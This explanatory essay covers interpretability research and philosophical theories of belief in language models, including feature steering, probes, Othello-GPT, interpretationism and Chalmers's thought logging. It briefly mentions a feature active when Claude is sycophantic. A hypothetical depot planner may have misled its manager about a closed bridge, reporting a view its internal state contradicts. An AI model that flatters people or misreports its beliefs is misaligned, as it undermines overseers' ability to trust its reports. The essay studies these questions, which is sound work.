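*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model normally answers "Austin", but when Jack Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital, and that these features represent which state it is.

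Other features mark whether a name is familiar. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions in Gemma 2 models that separated known from unknown athletes, cities, films and songs. Strengthening the "known" direction for an invented athlete made the model more likely to make up facts about him, and strengthening the "unknown" direction made it more likely to refuse to answer questions about real people.

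Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Claude. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the experimenters switched on the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

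A feature that is active for Michael Jordan and many other famous people can't stand for any one of them. It may represent that the model has relevant information, or only that the name is familiar. Another example in the study suggests that it represents familiarity. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he didn't write, probably because it was trained on plenty of text about him but couldn't retrieve his papers. In Batkin's case, switching on the features produced an answer, but the name still referred to nobody, so the answer wasn't wrong about anyone.

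### Maps and boards

A set of states can also match the positions of many things at once. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probes explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the locations of places around the world. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died and when artworks appeared.

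The researchers also left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The probes put those countries' towns in roughly the right direction but not in the right place. So the activations contained some geography that the probes had not learned from the labels, though labels were still necessary for accurate coordinates.

Such a map could come from people's tendency to mention neighbouring cities together. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used this tendency to estimate the positions of American cities from word statistics alone. This makes a successful probe weak evidence that the model uses locations as such, though the map could still be about the cities, since geography explains the tendency. Better evidence came later in 2023, when Yida Chen and colleagues changed spatial representations in two smaller language models. The changes affected the models' predictions and their performance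 on a task that needed geographical information.

The evidence that a model uses such states is stronger for Othello-GPT, which was trained on records of Othello moves. In the original study, Kenneth Li and colleagues edited its activations to represent boards that no legal game could produce. The model could not have memorised moves for these boards, but the moves it predicted were mostly legal on them.

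In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board. When a model got the board wrong, its board often still allowed the same next moves as the right one. So a model may keep the information it needs to predict moves but lose some of what distinguishes boards that allow the same moves.

Othello is also an unusually easy case for reference because the record of moves completely determines the board, so an internal state that tracks the record must also track the game. A city, by contrast, can change without anyone writing about it, so a state that tracks what is written about the city may not track the city itself.

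### Paris, France, and Paris, Texas

Paris, France and Paris, Texas make a good test, because the same word has to lead to different internal states. In "Paris, Texas", the activation at "Paris" can't reflect "Texas", which comes after it, so experimenters should either measure the activation at a later word or put the context first, as in "In north-east Texas, she drove to Paris."

Suppose a probe on a model's internal states distinguishes mentions of Paris, France from mentions of Paris, Texas. The probe might only be detecting neighbouring words such as "Texas" or "drove". To rule that out, experimenters could test it on descriptions that share no words with the training examples, such as "the French capital" and "the seat of Lamar County". If the probe still worked, the state would not be tied to the name. They could then replace the internal state for the Texan city with the one for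 the French city while the model completed "The nearest large river to Paris is". If the answer changed from the Red River to the Seine, that would show that later layers use the state to determine which city is meant.

A state that passed all three tests would be much better labeled "Paris, France" than "the word 'Paris'". But these tests can't settle the question Williams and colleagues ask, which is whether language models represent real entities or only how words are distributed. Each test starts with text and ends with text or a label, so a state that stood for the body of writing about the French capital would pass too. More tests of the same sort wouldn't help, since the permutation argument applies however rich the structure is.

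Mistakes also don't settle whether a model's internal state is about the world or about the text it was trained on. Suppose every source misplaces the Texan town by 100 miles, in Oklahoma, and the model's map does the same. The map could be an accurate record of what people write, or it could be wrong about the town, just as a person who learned geography from those sources would have a false belief about the town, as Luke had about Peano. Which it is depends on facts such as what training selected the state for. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* therefore treats features for particular entities as indirect evidence, and only for derivative reference.

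Paris, Texas, has an Eiffel Tower topped with a red cowboy hat. If a resident of that town and a tourist in France both type "I'm standing under the Eiffel Tower in Paris", the model computes the same activations for both. Its internal state for the French city is probably active both times, although the resident means the Texan town. If she adds that the tower has a hat on top, an experimenter can check whether a state for the Texan town replaces the one for the French city.

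## The view that semantic properties belong to the whole system

Interpretationists think that a whole system has beliefs, and that it has whichever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does. On this view, no part of the system is true or refers to anything by itself, just as no single player in a football team is two goals ahead. When a language model reads that Ann and Bob swap what they are holding, it may form no internal state for "Ann has the map" and still answer correctly once someone asks. Interpretationists can say that the model believed this before the question came, whereas anyone who thinks that a belief is a particular internal state would have to say that it didn't.

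In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was a good guide to how the program played, but nothing in the program represented that rule. The tendency came from many other features working together.

### Three versions of interpretationism

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a stranger without already knowing the stranger's language or beliefs. Suppose Kurt holds the sentence "Es regnet" true almost always when it is raining near him and rarely otherwise, so an interpreter concludes that it means that it is raining. If Kurt then says it on a dry day, he may have a false belief about the weather, or the sentence may mean something else, and the interpreter can't tell which from that utterance alone. Davidson's solution was a principle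 of charity, on which the interpreter should choose an interpretation that makes the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent. He also held that there is nothing more to what Kurt believes and means than a fully informed interpreter could work out.

In his 1974 reply to Davidson, David Lewis imagined interpreting a stranger called Karl. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may use every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain. Lewis's principle of charity also differs from Davidson's, in that the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs he ought to have given his evidence. If every book Karl has read contains the same mistake, the interpreter should attribute that mistake to him.

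Dennett's version requires only predictive success. To take what he called the intentional stance towards a system, we assume it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this works reliably, the system is a believer. If two sets of beliefs predict its behaviour equally well, Dennett thought there was no fact about which is right. Lewis thought a serious tie would show that we had overlooked a constraint on interpretation.

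*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which the difference matters. A model secretly picks an item and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose it picks a violin and its internal state later drifts to a viola. It has said that the item has strings and is played with a bow, which is true of both instruments. An interpreter who has only these answers has no reason to say that the model switched items, but one who can also inspect the model's internal state might.

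### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel proposed in 2002 that to believe something is to have, more or less, the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes a shop has moved will tend to say so, walk to the new address and feel surprised if she sees it at the old one. Someone who tells everyone the shop has moved but keeps walking to the old address fits only part of this pattern, and Schwitzgebel calls her state in-between believing. Once we have described how she is disposed to act, think and feel, he thinks no question remains about whether she really believes it.

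Some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, so a language model may be unable to fit the whole pattern. Schwitzgebel has since offered a modified notion, "belief*", which Chalmers describes as a way to avoid questions about consciousness. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues cite Schwitzgebel for their view that beliefs guide action, but they identify beliefs with particular representations. On Schwitzgebel's account, a representation that steers one answer would be neither necessary nor sufficient for belief.

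### Fodor's claim and the Blockhead objection

Jerry Fodor held that believing that the hut is to the north consists of having an internal representation with that content, which plays the causal role of a belief. His main reason was that particular beliefs cause particular actions. The hiker walked north because of her belief about the hut, not her other beliefs, so something in her must correspond to that belief. Fodor could accept Dennett's description of the chess program, because a tendency that emerges from the whole program need not be one of the beliefs it reasons with. The program's record of where the pieces stand is a better candidate for such a belief.

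Ned Block raised a different objection in 1981, with an imaginary machine now known as Blockhead. Its programmers store a sensible reply to everything a person could sensibly say at every point in a conversation of limited length, and the machine looks up each reply. If the person chose among 1,000 remarks at each of ten turns, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences of remarks. The table would be too large to build, but it is logically possible. The machine would talk as well as an intelligent person, but most people judge that it would understand nothing.

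Real systems can't work this way, so good conversation remains strong evidence of intelligence. But Block's objection is about what intelligence consists in, and for that a possible case is enough. The objection does more damage to Davidson and Dennett than to Lewis, whose interpreter can look inside the system and find the table. Blockhead shows that the way a system produces its behaviour matters, but not that each belief must be a separate state, as Fodor thought.

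### Grzankowski's case for looking inside

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, uses Blockhead to argue against a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks based on psychological research and concluded that it showed sparks of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we already know that her brain resembles an adult's, so intelligence is the best explanation of her success. We lack that background knowledge about a language model. The argument doesn't depend on how well a model scores, so it also applies to the more capable models released since.

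Grzankowski also argues that intelligence requires a system to use its internal signals because of what they mean. Following Fred Dretske's later work, he illustrates this with a thermostat. A drop in temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a circuit and turns on the boiler. That explains why the boiler came on just then. Explaining why the strip is wired to the boiler requires mentioning that its shape indicates the temperature, which is why an engineer put it there. Grzankowski thinks that training could similarly connect a neural network's internal signals to its behavior because of what they indicate, and that only research on the network's internal workings could establish this.

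His example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, partly supports the other side. Investigators tested Hans with blinkers and with questioners who didn't know the answers, and discovered that he was reading people's unintended cues. They didn't need to look inside the horse. But no such test would expose Blockhead if its table covered the test.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers calls his programme propositional interpretability. It aims to explain a system through its propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence (a credence) towards something that could be true or false. His central challenge is thought logging, which means building a second system that records these attitudes as they change. Part of a log for a chess-playing system might look like this:

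- Goal: to win the game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to move the queen to f8.

A list of active features would not be enough to tell us what a system is thinking. If a sparse autoencoder found features for Bob, Alice and debt, the list would be the same whether Bob owed Alice money or Alice owed Bob. Even if the list included the whole proposition, it might not show whether the system believed that Bob was in debt, wanted him to be, or was only supposing it for the sake of argument. Some features aren't concepts at all. Anthropic's researchers found one that is active when Claude is being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

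Each existing method supplies part of what a log needs. Sparse autoencoders can find features that researchers didn't think to look for, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions. Probes can test for whole propositions, but usually only ones researchers chose in advance. A model's written reasoning is in sentences, but it is often wrong about why the model gave its answer. Chalmers is most hopeful about the propositional probes that Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt built in 2024, which use the labels that link names with attributes to recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy".

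If externalism is right, the log would also need facts from outside the algorithm, such as whether the nearby lake contains water or XYZ. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter these facts when they are known, and otherwise using narrower descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

### Tsvetkov's doubts

Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, doubts that the propositional probes have found propositions. The network has separate vectors for "Bob" and "Peru", with the same label added to each. She compares this to putting two files under one folder label, which doesn't merge their contents. The probe puts the parts together, so the proposition may exist only in the probe's output. She also notes that nothing in this scheme represents the relation "lives in". This is a serious gap because the same two words with the same label would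 also fit "Bob visited Peru".

Her demand for a single unified representation is harder to justify. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps showed that the model itself uses the labels that the probe detects. Fodor would still want a structured state, but Lewis's interpreter could attribute to the whole model the belief that Bob lives in Peru even if it had no such state. Tsvetkov asks what this attribution would add to a description of labelled concepts. One answer is that it might predict the model's behaviour in untested situations, but researchers would have to show that it does.

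She also doubts that attitudes can be matched to activations. Researchers have described a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and one could take it to encode a desire not to help. But later work found that many independent directions can produce refusals. Directions for different features also overlap. If one attitude had the direction (1, 0) and another had (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (1, 0) would score 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, even if the second attitude were absent.

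Finally, a log might never end. A system that believes that moving the queen will win arguably also believes that either moving the queen will win or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without limit. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes, but Tsvetkov doubts that filtering solves the problem. The problem seems less troubling for an interpretationist, who can record whatever helps to explain the system's next action.

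### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise finding an internal state and checking it against a list of conditions for belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's. They argue that a state could meet the conditions even if the model merely accepted the statement without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence. Acceptance and belief both guide action and have to be fairly consistent, but acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across settings. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the system does.

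They support this with a case from neuroscience. Researchers studying electric fish had used electrical signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals. Using similar signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The case supports studying behaviour first, but the filter was still inside the fish. Researchers could also vary the stakes while running a probe, so the problem is testing a state in only one setting, not looking inside. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can be useful, but they think many practical questions can be answered without deciding whether models have beliefs. For example, Jiayi Geng and colleagues found in 2025 that reading or debating changed models' stated views and their choices. Those changes matter to anyone deploying a model, whether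 or not they are changes in belief.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where they argue that systems like ChatGPT literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. This is a plain description of what it does, not a metaphor.
2. Answering questions in this way requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief.
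3. Making suggestions is a kind of action, and action requires intentions and desires.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and desires.

Friedman and Duede reject the reply that the system is "just" predicting tokens, since a low-level description doesn't rule out a higher-level one. They also hold that research on a network's mechanisms is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. They imagine a module that constrains how a brain works without being part of its neural circuits, so recordings of neurons would never reveal it.

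The argument's weak point is its first step, because Blockhead, a lookup table, also seems to answer questions. If it literally does, the argument implies that a lookup table has knowledge. If it doesn't, then whether a system answers questions depends partly on its internal workings, so we can't simply observe that ChatGPT does.

### When the probe, the answer and the actions disagree

Suppose a language model plans deliveries for a depot. A probe on its activations assigns a probability of 0.9 to "The north bridge is closed", but when the manager asks, the model answers that the bridge is open. It then sends furniture over the bridge and medicine by a southern road that takes an hour longer.

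A lorry that finds the bridge closed loses 2 hours. For medicine, the depot treats the delay as ten times as costly, equivalent to 20 hours. If c is the model's credence that the bridge is closed, a rational planner takes the southern road when c times the loss is more than 1 hour:

- Sending the furniture over the bridge makes sense if 2c < 1, so c is below 0.5.
- Sending the medicine south makes sense if 20c > 1, so c is above 0.05.

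A credence of 0.2 that the bridge is closed explains both routes. It also explains the answer, since at that credence the bridge is more likely to be open than closed. If the credence were 0.9, as the probe indicated, the furniture would have gone south too.

| View | What it attributes to the model |
|---|---|
| Davidson, Dennett | A credence between 0.05 and 0.5 that the bridge is closed |
| Lewis | The same, unless the model's inner workings favour another interpretation |
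| Schwitzgebel | A mixed pattern, perhaps in-between believing |
| Fodor | A belief that the bridge is closed, if the state that the probe reads has the causal role of a belief |
| Grzankowski | A representation of the closure, if training gave the state its role because it indicates closures |
| Cappelen and Dever | Probably a belief that the bridge is open, since that was its answer |
| Friedman and Duede | Nothing yet, until tests separate belief from acceptance |

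Experiments could test some of these disagreements. If pushing the probed state towards "open" made the model send the medicine over the bridge, Fodor's followers would have a good case that the model believed the bridge was closed and had misled the manager. If nothing changed, the probe may have read something else, such as the content of a driver's message that the model had discounted. To test Friedman and Duede's question, the experimenters could add a batch of medicine that loses only 2 hours if delayed. A planner with a credence of 0.2 would send this batch over the bridge, while one that simply accepts that the bridge is closed whenever it handles medicine would send it south.

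Research on real models has found similar gaps. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that beliefs decoded from models' activations during strategic games were generally more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of the belief a model acts as though it has, especially in highly capable models. These results are compatible because the more accurate probability need not be the one that guides the model's choices, just as the referee who ignored his linesmen had an accurate signal but a false belief.

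Sometimes no single number fits the model's behaviour. An interpreter could then conclude that the model has no belief on the matter, or that its beliefs are inconsistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) judges reported beliefs by their link with the system's actions, and argues that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that break the laws of probability. That seems right for people, but an interpreter who may freely add inconsistent beliefs can fit any behaviour.

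### Systems with memory and tools

Suppose the model saves a note that the north bridge is closed until Friday. The next morning it starts afresh with the same weights, reads the note and sends all the lorries south. A copy of the model at another depot has no such note and sends its lorries over the bridge. The weights are the same at both depots, so the belief that the bridge is closed can't belong to the weights. If engineers replaced the first model with a different one that read the same notes, the lorries would presumably still go south.

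In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears content in such systems. They list as candidates the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole arrangement, and the loop of tool use over time. They suggest that different components may get their content in different ways. For example, the note's words could get their meaning from how people use English, and the activations that respond to them could get theirs from training.

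An interpretationist would attribute the belief to whichever system's behavior it helps to predict, which here is the model together with its notes and route-planning tool. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a similar view of people in 1998. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others.

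Friedman and Duede instead treat tools and the text in a model's context as parts of its environment. On their view, the model learns each morning that the bridge is closed, while on Clark and Chalmers's view, the system has believed this all along. Both views predict the same routes. But if a stranger changed the note overnight to read "open", the model would have received false information on Friedman and Duede's view. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the system's belief would have changed while the model wasn't running.
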